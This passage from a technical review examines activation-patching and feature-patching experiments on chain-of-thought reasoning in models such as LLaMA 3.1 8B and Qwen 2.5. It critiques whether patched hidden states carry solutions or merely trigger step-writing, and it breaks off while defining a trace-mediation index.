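A patch can also create a dependence that is absent from the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output.

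Suppose the receiving run has $x=1$ and the source run has $x=5$. The experimenter patches only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mix of the first two units. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the counterfactual answer. The patch produces this answer by moving part of the difference between the runs from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, into the second, which the network otherwise never uses. An experimenter who looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that the network stores $x$ along this direction.

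The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is an illusion. They point out that the one-direction patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. They also show that the proposed test for illusions would reject even the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the input.

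Kang and colleagues' two main types of intervention, text edits and whole-state patches, are less prone to this problem because neither changes a single direction in isolation. Subtracting the doubt direction is more prone to it because it moves the hidden state along one direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend working with the full hidden state that passes from layer to layer and checking what later components do with the patched information.

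Even without a dormant direction, a patch can create a state unlike any that the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state makes the network answer A, as expected, but in one case the change works only through a unit that is inactive for every natural A and B state. The network then gives the predicted answer through a computation it doesn't normally use.

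Unnatural states can also hide a dependence if later layers cannot use the patched value in its unfamiliar surroundings. They can be harmless when later layers ignore the unusual part, but Grant and colleagues show that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the output in another. They advise testing several contexts and reporting how far patched states lie from natural ones. They also discuss moving patched states back into the natural range, and training interventions with a penalty for leaving it. In a synthetic task, this penalty cut one measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller distances lower the risk of hidden pathways but do not rule them out.

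A check on individual hidden states could miss the conflict in the addition traces, because the patched state for 611 and the frozen attention weights each come from an ordinary run. Only their combination with the rest of the trace is unusual. Macar and colleagues avoid such insertions by resampling the model's own text, but a model that rarely makes mistakes in simple sums will seldom write 611 by itself. Changing every copy of a number removes much of the conflict, but then the experiment no longer shows which copy the model uses.

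## Moving the state of one reasoning token into a direct-answer run

Kang and colleagues patched a trace that already contained most of the sum, whereas Mehrafarin and colleagues moved the state of a single trace token to the end of a direct-answer prompt, which has no trace. If the model then gets the answer right, the state has supplied something that the direct-answer run lacked.

The moved state may carry part of the solution, such as an intermediate result or the answer itself, or it may just make the model start writing steps. In the second case, the model solves the problem from scratch, and the state need not contain anything about the solution.

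The experiment uses the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 3 and then 4 of them, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. For every problem, the model first writes a trace. The researchers save the state of each trace token at every other layer and at the last layer, then insert these states one at a time into the direct-answer run, each at the layer it came from. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any change in the output comes from the patch. The last number in the output counts as the answer.

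| Share of problems | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right with the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes nearly all the problems that the trace got wrong. LLaMA's traces got about 200 problems wrong, and all but six of these had a successful patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information for the right answer even when the trace ends in a wrong one.

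### The best of thousands of attempts

The latest version of the paper calls the measure in the last row "patch recoverability". It is very lenient, because one successful attempt per problem is enough. LLaMA's traces on GSM8K average about 172 tokens, and the researchers patched 17 of its 32 layers, which makes roughly 2,900 attempts per problem. Identifying the successful attempt also requires the answer key. In the other two rows, the model gets a single attempt.

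If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right number, at least one of 2,900 attempts would succeed on roughly 95% of problems. Attempts on the same problem are far from independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how rarely any single state needs to work for the overall rate to reach 99.5%.

Repeated sampling has the same effect without any patching. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled many solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size. On MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, at least one of 100 samples was right for 82.9% of problems, and at least one of 10,000 for 98.44%. Without the answer key, the best method they tested for choosing among the samples got only about 41% of problems right. Finding the right answer somewhere among thousands of outputs is therefore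 weak evidence that the model has the answer in any useful sense. A comparable baseline for the patching experiment would be about 2,900 random samples from the unpatched direct-answer prompt.

One sample problem shows how a patch can succeed by luck. James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other 4 years younger, at $3 for a pack of 5. He needs 20 candles, or four packs, so he spends $12. The trace ended with the wrong answer, $6. After a patch from the word "pack" at layer 3, the model wrote only "12". This is correct, but 12 is also the older son's age, so the model could have copied it from the question.

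### Which single patches work

The success rate of individual patches is more informative. The researchers first calculate it for each problem and then average over problems, so that a long trace doesn't count for more than a short one. For a group of patches $G$, such as all patches at one layer,

$$\mathrm{PSR}(G) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\text{successful patches in } G_s}{\text{all patches in } G_s}$$

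where $G_s$ contains the patches in the group that belong to problem $s$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of problems that have any. Averaged over all tokens and layers, roughly 26% of patches succeed in LLaMA and 29% in Qwen.

The success rate depends on the layer. In LLaMA it is lowest at layer 5 (18.2%) and highest at layer 17 (32.7%). In Qwen it is lowest at layer 7 (24.4%) and highest at the last layer. The rate also falls from the first quarter of the trace's tokens to the last quarter, from 33.6% to 22.0% in LLaMA and from 36.0% to 23.2% in Qwen. If states helped by carrying results, one would expect the opposite, since the model has worked out more by the end of a trace.

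The differences between types of token are larger still.

| Type of token | Example | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "eats" | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Person or thing in the problem | "Janet" | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Number outside a calculation | 18 in "answer: 18" | 32.3% | 17.6% |
| Other words | "the", "for" | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Result of a calculation | 13 in "16 - 3 = 13" | 19.2% | 11.9% |
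| Operator | "-" | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Counted quantity | 3 in "3 eggs" | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| Number going into a calculation | 16 in "16 - 3 = 13" | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Punctuation, units, equals signs and step labels lie between 13% and 22%. Even filler words like "the" do much better than the results of calculations.

The 20.7% from the random-vector control isn't directly comparable to the average success rate of 26%, because the control used only patches that had already worked, and most of those presumably came from easy problems. The control also can't show whether the patched state carries a solution or only signals the model to start writing, since noise would destroy both equally.

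### What the model writes after a patch

The outputs help to answer this question. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted them into seven types. The table gives LLaMA's results for states from the first and last quarters of the trace, and the success rate of each type over the whole trace.

| Output after the patch | First quarter | Last quarter | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps in sentences | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
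| Equations with little text | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One short step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Bare answer | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| Text without an answer | 7.1% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Nothing | 6.3% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Noise | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Patched answers given without steps are right 10.8% of the time, barely more often than LLaMA's answers without a patch (8.7%). For states from the first three quarters of the trace, the rate is between 8.4% and 9.1%, so these states seem to add nothing. For states from the last quarter, it rises to 15.3%, so some of them probably carry the answer, which the trace has usually stated by then. If anything, 15.3% is low for tokens that can attend to the finished answer.

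About 83% of LLaMA's successful patches led the model to write at least one step or equation, based on multiplying each output type's share of the outputs by its success rate. The proportion is 90% for patches from the first quarter of the trace and 66% for those from the last.

The mix of output types can also explain why early states work better. If outputs from the last quarter kept their own mix but had the first quarter's success rate for each type, about 22% would be correct, almost exactly the observed rate. Late states succeed less often because they more often lead to a bare answer or to nothing. They also do somewhat worse when the output contains steps, but their bare answers are correct more often, which makes up for the difference.

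Another experiment replaces the lenient search through thousands of patches with a single fixed location, defined by a relative position in the trace and a layer. The researchers took the state at that location from each problem's own trace. When LLaMA had enough room to write, the best location in the first quarter of the trace gave the right answer on 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the length limit. No single location in any later quarter exceeded 24%. The researchers used the answer key to choose the best location, but they used the same location for all problems, and 80% is close to LLaMA's accuracy with an ordinary trace.

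At such an early point, the trace contains little or no written work. A state there could hold results that the model computed while reading the question, but if it held the answer, the model could give it immediately. Instead, early patches need longer outputs to work. When the output is shorter than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the trace work best, but only after a search through 50 or more locations. An early state apparently causes the model to start writing a trace and do the arithmetic as it writes.

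### The choice of the first word

Patching at the last layer shows that a state needs to carry little information for the patch to succeed. At that layer, the patched state can affect the run only through the choice of the next token, yet Qwen's success rate is highest there.

LLaMA's sample outputs include an example of this kind of patch. In the problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the model has to find his profit. The trace gave $120,000. The researchers patched in a state labelled "increases" at layer 32, LLaMA's last. The model's output then began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and ended with the correct profit, $70,000. Because the patch was at the last layer, it could determine only the first word, so the model must have worked out both amounts itself.

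This is one of ten sample outputs. All five patches at layer 13 or above made the model begin with the labelled word. For example, a patch labelled "Rate" gave "Rate = 1200 miles / 3 hours", and one labelled "find" gave "find the number of pears George has". None of the five patches at layer 11 or below did so. Each state was probably saved at the point where the model was about to write the labelled word. In the upper layers, such a state already favours that word, so moving it into the direct-answer run makes the model write the word first.

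This account rests on only ten selected examples, but it would explain the differences between token types. An output that begins with "find" or "need" can't be a bare number, so the model has to continue with a sentence, which leads into a solution. If the output begins with a number, the model can stop there because it has already followed the instruction to give only the result. Patching in verbs produced multi-step solutions written in sentences 30.4% of the time, and more than 60% of those outputs were correct. Numbers produced a bare answer in 69% to 81% of patches, depending on the type of number. Operators most often produced equations (42.5%).

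Changing the first word can have a large effect without any patching. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) reports that models that get a question wrong when answering immediately will often write out correct steps if they start from a less probable first token. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), reasoning models wrote longer traces on GSM8K when forced to start with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". A control experiment could insert "find" or "Rate" into the direct-answer run as text and compare the success rate with that of the patch. If the patch succeeded more often, the difference would come from something in the state beyond the word.

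The switch needs a different explanation at low layers, where the patches did not determine the first word. Low-layer states are also unlikely to contain a solution, since after a single layer a state contains little more than the word and some of its context. Yet in one sample, which asks how many jellyfish 5 springs create in 4 hours if each creates one per second, patching in the state of "jelly" at layer 1 made LLaMA write 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000, which is correct. Perhaps disturbing the direct-answer run was enough to cause the switch, as it seems to have been for the random vectors.

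When a patch recovers the right answer from a wrong trace, the patched state doesn't have to contain a solution that the trace later lost. In another sample, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question is how many additional hours it needs for another 2,000 miles. The trace correctly found 5 hours, then subtracted the original 3 and answered 2. The state that led to the correct answer came from the token "Rate", near the start of the trace and before the mistake. Patching it in gave the model a second attempt, in which it computed the 5 hours again and stopped without subtracting 3.

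Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that successful patches are more common when the trace is correct. In a random pair of problems, one with a correct trace and one with a wrong trace, the problem with the correct trace has the higher share of successful patches about 82% of the time. They take this to mean that wrong traces contain less of the information needed to solve the problem. But if each patch starts a new attempt, easy problems will have more successes regardless of what the states contain.

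This kind of design has a general problem when the model can read the question for itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines two methods that insert a hidden state into a second prompt and have a model describe it. On the benchmark tests, neither did better than a baseline without access to the state. In the GSM8K experiment, the receiving run contains the whole question, so the model can produce a correct output without getting any fact about the problem from the state. Patching in a state from a different question's trace would test this directly, because that state could still prompt the model to start writing but couldn't carry the right solution.

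There is already good evidence that LLaMA 3.1 8B has a question-independent switch. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) raised the model's direct-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3% by strengthening a single feature at the first generated token. They used the same feature for every question.

### Do result tokens hold the results?

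In these experiments, the token for a result is one of the least useful to move, though it should be one of the most useful if the tokens of a trace are like variables. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that words carry more of what the model needs to solve the problem than mathematical tokens do.

However, the low rate is not evidence against results being stored there. Take "16 - 3 = 13" from the problem about Janet's ducks. If the patch transfers the 13 perfectly, a model that has been told to give only a number will probably write "13". The answer to the problem is 18, so this counts as a failure. Most results in a trace are intermediate, and for those the success criterion treats the transfer that the variable account predicts as a failure. To reach 18, a model that combined the 13 with the question would still need to know that 13 is the number of eggs left after breakfast, and then do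 two more steps without writing them.

The right test would compare the bare answer with the number at the patched token. If patches of "13" mostly gave "13", result tokens would hold their results after all, and the low success rate would only mean that one intermediate result doesn't solve the problem. In LLaMA, numbers outside a calculation fit this expectation. Patching them succeeds 32.3% of the time, far more often than patching other numbers, and the researchers attribute this to the fact that they often state the final answer.

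So these rates don't conflict with Kudo and colleagues' results from patching inside a trace. When they patched the equation that states a sub-answer, the next digit that depended on it changed, because the model could use the new value with the rest of the trace. Mehrafarin and colleagues removed the surrounding trace, and a token that is essential within a calculation can be nearly useless without it.

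### A direction for each question

In a follow-up from November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas studied the same two models on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. The tasks are GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched the state of every trace token, up to 400 per question, into the direct-answer prompt. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

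A linear probe can often distinguish recovering states from failed ones. Given a random state of each kind from the same task, the probe scores the recovering one higher 83.6% of the time in LLaMA and 79.6% in Qwen, where chance is 50%. All test states came from questions not used to train it. Because early tokens succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. However, a control probe that could learn only the success rate at each position scored 55.2% in LLaMA and 53.2% in Qwen, so position explains little of the result.

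The control doesn't rule out that differences between questions explain the probe's score. Easy questions have more recovering states, so a probe that detected easy questions would score well even if it couldn't tell apart the states within one trace. Separate scores for each question would settle this. The average score fell to 66.3% in LLaMA and 63.0% in Qwen when probes were tested on a task they weren't trained on, so the difference between the groups is only partly the same across tasks.

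They then averaged the recovering states of each question, and separately its failed states. From the two averages they built a direction that points towards the recovering states and partly away from the failed ones. In the direct-answer run, they rotated the last prompt state $z$ once, before the model began to write, until it pointed along this direction $d_q$:

$$z \leftarrow \|z\|\,\frac{d_q}{\|d_q\|}$$

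The hidden state in the direct-answer run keeps its original length and takes only its direction from the reasoning trace. The intervention happens at a late layer, layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen.

Averaged over the 25 tasks, the rotation raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for an ordinary trace. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for a trace. LLaMA wrote 19 tokens per question instead of 197, and Qwen wrote 19 instead of 245. On questions that both the direct answer and the trace got wrong, the rotation gave the right answer 64% of the time in LLaMA and 70% in Qwen.

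One rotation at the start works much better than continued steering. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the state at every generated token towards the average recovering state, accuracy reached at most 53% in one model and 59% in the other, and with full rotation it fell to 6% in both. They conclude that the model computes the answer itself after the initial change, and that further changes interfere. This fits the idea of a switch, at least for tasks where the model goes on to write steps.

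### What the answer key contributes

The researchers can build these directions only for questions whose answers they already know, because they identify the recovering states by comparing the output of every patch with the answer key. The model must also write a full trace first, and the researchers must run one patch for each of its tokens, so only the final run saves tokens.

The table shows LLaMA's results on a few tasks. The averaged direction combines the directions of all questions in the task.

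| Task | No change | Trace | Question's own direction | Average of failed states | Averaged direction | Tokens with own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 86% | 6% | 32% | 39 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 82% | 1% | 48% | 55 |
| Boolean Expressions | 58% | 84% | 100% | 7% | 54% | 3 |
| StrategyQA | 64% | 75% | 87% | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| Ruin Names | 71% | 62% | 93% | 1% | 42% | 8 |
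| Mean of 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 85% | 9% | 46% | 19 |

On Boolean Expressions, the answer is either True or False, and the model writes only three tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that the model can read the answer from the question in such cases. A simpler explanation is that a state which pushes the model towards one option counts as recovering whenever that option is correct. The average of a question's recovering states then pushes towards the correct option because the answer key was used to select them. Consistent with this, about half of all patches succeed on Qwen's two-option tasks, as they would if the states pushed towards either option at random.

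The same concern applies to Ruin Names, where the model picks the most humorous edit of a name from a list. Writing a reasoning trace lowers LLaMA's accuracy on this task, but the question's own direction raises it to 93% within eight tokens. A push towards the correct letter seems a much more plausible explanation for that gain than hidden reasoning.

For arithmetic, it is more plausible that the rotation switches the model to writing out steps. In one problem, Ali has $21, and Leila gives him half of her $100. LLaMA answered 121 directly, but after the rotation it wrote "add $21 and $50. $21 + $50 = $71". The averaged direction gained more than ten points only on GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, and its mean over the 25 tasks shows no gain. On GSM8K it raised LLaMA from 9% to 32% and Qwen from 20% to 44%, about a third of the improvement from using each question's own direction. An averaged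 direction can't contain the solution to any particular problem, so this part of the improvement probably comes from making the model write steps.

The remaining two thirds depend on the individual question. The direction may select a good first step, such as "add" in Ali's problem, or it may contain numbers from the solution. The averaged direction may also just be poor at starting the reasoning. The states come from all over the trace and from a late layer, where they largely encode different upcoming words, so averaging them may blur the part that starts it. He et al. got LLaMA to 68.4% on GSM8K with another averaged vector, the mean difference between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that ask for a direct answer.

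The method doesn't work yet without the answer key. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, and accuracy was the same as without any intervention. So the high accuracy shows that some change to one late state leads to the right answer for most questions, but not that the model has the information to find that change.

A control could measure how much the answer key contributes. The researchers would choose a wrong answer for each question, label the states that lead to it as recovering, and build the direction in the same way. If the model then gave the chosen wrong answer about as often as it now gives the right one, the result would show that a direction can push the model to many different answers, depending on which one the experimenter chooses. If wrong answers proved much harder to reach, the states would have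 to contain something that favours the right answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas did not run this control. Their closest experiment rotated the state towards the average of the failed states, which lowered mean accuracy to 9% in LLaMA and 16% in Qwen. On tasks with two options, guessing would give about 50%, but LLaMA fell to 7% on Boolean Expressions and 5% on StrategyQA. The rotation may have pushed it to the wrong option nearly every time, which would suggest that wrong answers are about as easy to induce as right ones. However, outputs without a readable answer also count as wrong, so the low scores could partly mean that the model stopped answering. Counting how often it gave the opposite option would distinguish these explanations. On GSM8K, the test would need one particular wrong number for each question, such as the 121 that LLaMA first gave for Ali, and enough states that lead to that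 number.

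## Moving features and attention heads from a reasoning run

Mehrafarin and colleagues moved whole hidden states into a direct-answer run, so they could not tell which part of a state had helped. The state at the "13" of "16 - 3 = 13" may hold the value 13, but it also reflects the token's position, the equation's format and the word likely to come next. Moving the value alone would make a changed answer much easier to interpret.

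An experimenter can divide a state by attention head. Each layer adds the outputs of several heads to the state, so the experimenter can replace one head's output and leave the others unchanged.

Another way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

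The dictionary entries are called features, and the list $a$ gives the strength of each one. Training rewards a close match between $\hat h$ and $h$ but penalises the total strength, so most strengths in $a$ are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as an amount of money or the end of a calculation. To patch features, the experimenter replaces some of the strengths in $a$ and converts the list back into a state.

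### Features from a prompt with worked examples

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two small open models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In the reasoning run, the prompt contained three worked examples followed by a GSM8K problem. In the direct run, it contained only the problem. The researchers took the state of the last prompt token at layer 2 in both runs and moved a set $S$ of features into the direct run:

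$$a_{\mathrm{patched}}[S] = a_{\mathrm{reasoning}}[S], \qquad a_{\mathrm{patched}}[\bar S] = a_{\mathrm{direct}}[\bar S]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that differed most between the runs, and $\bar S$ is all the other features. The main comparison used 20 features, and further tests used 2 to 128. The researchers measured the change in the model's log-probability for the correct answer, on up to 1,000 problems per condition.

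| Dictionary size ratio | 2.8B, two features | 2.8B, many features | 70M, lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above +2.5 | about +1.8 | about −8 |
| 8 | above +3.2 | about +2.4 | about −3 |

With 20 features, most changes in the larger model were positive. In the smaller one, gains and losses were about equally common, and some were as large as 30. Chen and colleagues first called this a "clear scale threshold", but in the version published at AAAI in 2026 they describe it more cautiously as a contrast between two scales. The models differ in relative depth as well as size, because layer 2 is a third of the way up the 6-layer model but only a sixteenth of the way up the 32-layer one.

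A gain of 2.5 multiplies a probability by about 12, but the correct answer can still be unlikely afterwards, because models like these solve hardly any GSM8K problems. If the correct answer starts at one in 10,000, the patch raises it to about one in 800, and the model still gives a wrong answer. The correct answer may also become more likely only because every number does. Three worked examples make a solution the likely continuation, and a patch that carried only this information could make numbers in general more likely. Measuring the probability of wrong numbers of the same length would show whether the correct one gained more.

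The random control raises a further doubt. In the larger model, random features often worked better than the features that differed most (4.3 versus 1.2 in one example). Chen and colleagues conclude that many moderately active features share the useful information. But they describe the control as a uniform sample from the full dictionary, which probably has over 10,000 features for this model. Most of these features should be zero in both runs, so replacing 20 random ones would change almost nothing.

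The gain may then come from the procedure itself. Converting the features back into a state gives $\hat h$, which differs somewhat from $h$ even if the experimenter replaces no features. The curves for the larger model fit this explanation, since they jump with the first two features and then decline slightly. Running the procedure with zero features replaced would test this, but the reported curves start at one or two.

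The dictionaries cause another problem. The researchers trained one on reasoning prompts and another on direct prompts. If they encoded each run with its own dictionary, feature 500 in one run has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other, so the patch mixes unrelated features.

Even without these problems, the experiment would reveal little about intermediate results, because the patched state comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps. Patching it can show how worked examples change the model's state, but not what a trace stores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not follow effects through the reasoning process.

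### Patching about twelve heads together

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* uses tokens from a written trace. It tests Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers of 14 heads, on 32 problems from SVAMP, a benchmark of simple word problems. The model solved 21 of the problems with a trace and 10 without one.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a trace for a problem, and the researchers save the output of every head at every trace token.
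2. They insert these outputs one at a time into the direct-answer run, at the position just after "The answer is".
3. They average the effects over tokens of the same part of speech, such as nouns or numerals, and pick the three best heads for each.
4. They patch all the chosen heads together in one pass. This comes to about 12 heads per problem.

Patching a single head had no meaningful effect, so the results below are for the combined patch. This patch is unusual because one head's output may come from a verb in the trace and another's from a full stop.

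The first measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token in the patched run, $P$, with those in the reasoning run, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result ranges from 0, when the two runs give identical probabilities, to 0.693.

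The second measure concerns the correct answer. The margin $m$ is the score of the answer's first token minus the highest score of any other token, and the recovery ratio is the part of the difference between the two runs that the patch makes up:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{direct}}}{m_{\mathrm{reasoning}} - m_{\mathrm{direct}}}$$

| Source of the patched outputs | Divergence from the reasoning run | Margin recovered |
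|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0% |
| Trace for the same question | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Trace for another question | 0.259 | 9.6% |
| Random vectors | 0.402 | −0.3% |

On both measures, a patch scores higher when its result is closer to the reasoning run's, even on the 11 problems where that run gives the wrong answer. If a trace lowers the correct answer's margin, a patch that also lowers it gets a positive recovery ratio.

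### Why another question's trace can help

One SVAMP problem asks how many 4-square-foot tiles cover a 2-by-12-foot room, and its trace computes 2 × 12 = 24 and 24 / 4 = 6. Another is about a Ferris wheel with 18 seats, 10 of them broken, and 15 people per seat, so the answer is (18 − 10) × 15 = 120. If heads patched in from the tile trace carried the stored 24 or the final 6, they should push the Ferris wheel run towards a wrong number. A patch that helps across questions must therefore usually carry something the two problems share, such as a signal that the model should work out a result from the quantities in the question.

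Another question's trace provides 88% of the improvement from the question's own trace by the first measure, and 54% by the second. Most of the shift in the overall probabilities therefore seems not to depend on the question, while a larger part of the gain for the correct answer does. That part could include a stored intermediate result, but it could also come from the final answer, which the question's own trace usually states.

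The general signal must work differently from the whole-state patches on GSM8K, which mostly made the model write out steps. Here the researchers score the first token after "The answer is", so the model can't write steps first. The signal may help the model answer the right question. The direct-answer prompt includes one solved example, and when the researchers switched off the chosen heads on a problem about homework pages, the model copied the example's answer, 7, instead of giving the correct answer, 20.

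The researchers' method of choosing heads weakens the case for a general signal. Even when the outputs came from another question, the researchers kept the heads that brought the run closest to the receiving question's own reasoning run. With 336 heads and several parts of speech to choose from, some outputs of an unrelated trace will point in the right direction by chance. The researchers also kept the best heads in the random control, but there they had only one random vector per head to choose from.

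The tile and Ferris wheel problems, one of the tested pairs, show how such a coincidence could arise. The tile trace raised the probability of the first token of "120" from 42.9% to 56.7%. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so that token is "1", which is also the first token of the number 12 in the tile trace. The Ferris wheel's own trace lowered the probability to 5.1%, which shows how much the results vary between problems.

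Chance probably doesn't explain everything, though. Head 10 in layer 14 was chosen for 26 of the 32 questions when the outputs came from another question's trace. In the random control, no head was chosen more than 8 times. Choosing the heads on one set of questions and patching them on another would be a much cleaner test.

### What happens without these heads

The researchers also set the output of the chosen heads to zero. The table shows how many of 32 problems the model solved, for heads chosen by the divergence measure. In the last column, the model only had to complete an equation such as "28.0 - 15.0 =".

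| Heads set to zero | With a trace | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen with the same question's trace | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen with another question's trace | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen with random vectors | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Picked at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than an arbitrary set of the same size. But removing heads chosen for their response to random vectors damages the traces almost as much, so the method may partly select heads that strongly affect the output in general. The damage also goes beyond reasoning. Without the chosen heads, the model answered 28 to the equation above, and in the tile problem it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" without reaching an answer. The researchers therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions, including arithmetic and keeping the example separate from the question.

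### Removing features that both runs share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed features instead of adding them. They compared a model's state at the answer position when it answers directly with its state there after a written trace. One dictionary encodes both states, so a given feature means the same in each. They then subtracted every feature active in both states from the direct-answer state and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$:

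$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S_\cap} a_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat y \mid h) - P(\hat y \mid h')$$

Here $S_\cap$ is the set of shared features and $d_i$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$. The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace.

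Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially. Removing equally many features that were active in only one of the two states had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. Removing the shared features generally had the largest effect in the middle-to-late layers. The effect was high across most layers in the Qwen3 models but concentrated in a few layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

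Overlap between the two states predicted this effect poorly. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median $\Delta p$ only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues treat a large $\Delta p$ as evidence that the trace is faithful. However, both states come from the point where the model gives its answer, and the answer is the same in both, so the shared features probably include some that represent the answer itself. Removing those would lower the answer's probability whether or not the trace contributed anything, so $\Delta p$ could be just as large for post-hoc reasoning. A useful control would take the shared features from a different question with the same answer. If removing them had a similar effect, $\Delta p$ would mostly reflect the answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

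### What a test of one intermediate value would need

A feature-level version of the worked example would start from the trace with "B=5" and try to change only B's value, from 5 to 7. The experimenter would need one dictionary trained on trace tokens and a set of features for B's value. These features should respond to the value regardless of the equation's position or wording, but not to every 5 in the text. The experimenter would have to find them on separate problems, to avoid choosing features just because they happen to produce the desired answer.

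The patch itself should add only the difference between the two values,

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \left(a_i^{\mathrm{source}} - a_i^{\mathrm{receiving}}\right) d_i$$

which leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If the source run has the same value of B, the patch should then change almost nothing.

As with a whole-state patch, the digit after the held text "A=1+" should become 7. The reverse patch, which moves everything except the value features, is just as important and should leave that digit at 5. If the digit becomes 7, the state holds the value somewhere outside the chosen features.

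A whole-state patch at the same position and layer would show how large an effect to expect. If it produced the 7 much more often than the feature patch, the features would capture only part of the value, and a failed feature patch would be weak evidence that the model does not use the step.

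## Replacing a trace's states with states from a run without reasoning

The feature test predicts a specific new digit. A cruder test shows only whether the trace matters at all. It replaces the trace's states with states from a run without reasoning and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

If the probability hardly changes, the model may have bypassed the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as taking a direct path from the prompt to the answer. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026), Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore conclude that models often bypass the trace and that many traces are decorative. A second version of their paper, *Bypassing the Rationale*, extends the test to more models.

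### The mediation index

The text is fixed in both runs. Let $x_c$ be the prompt with a trace and $y$ a fixed answer. The researchers patch the trace's positions at one layer and measure the fall in the answer's log-probability:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{trace}} = \max\big(0,\ \log P(y \mid x_c) - \log P(y \mid x_c,\ \text{trace patched})\big)$$

The control drop, $\Delta_{\mathrm{control}}$, is the same quantity for a patch at equally many random positions outside the trace. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) compares the two:

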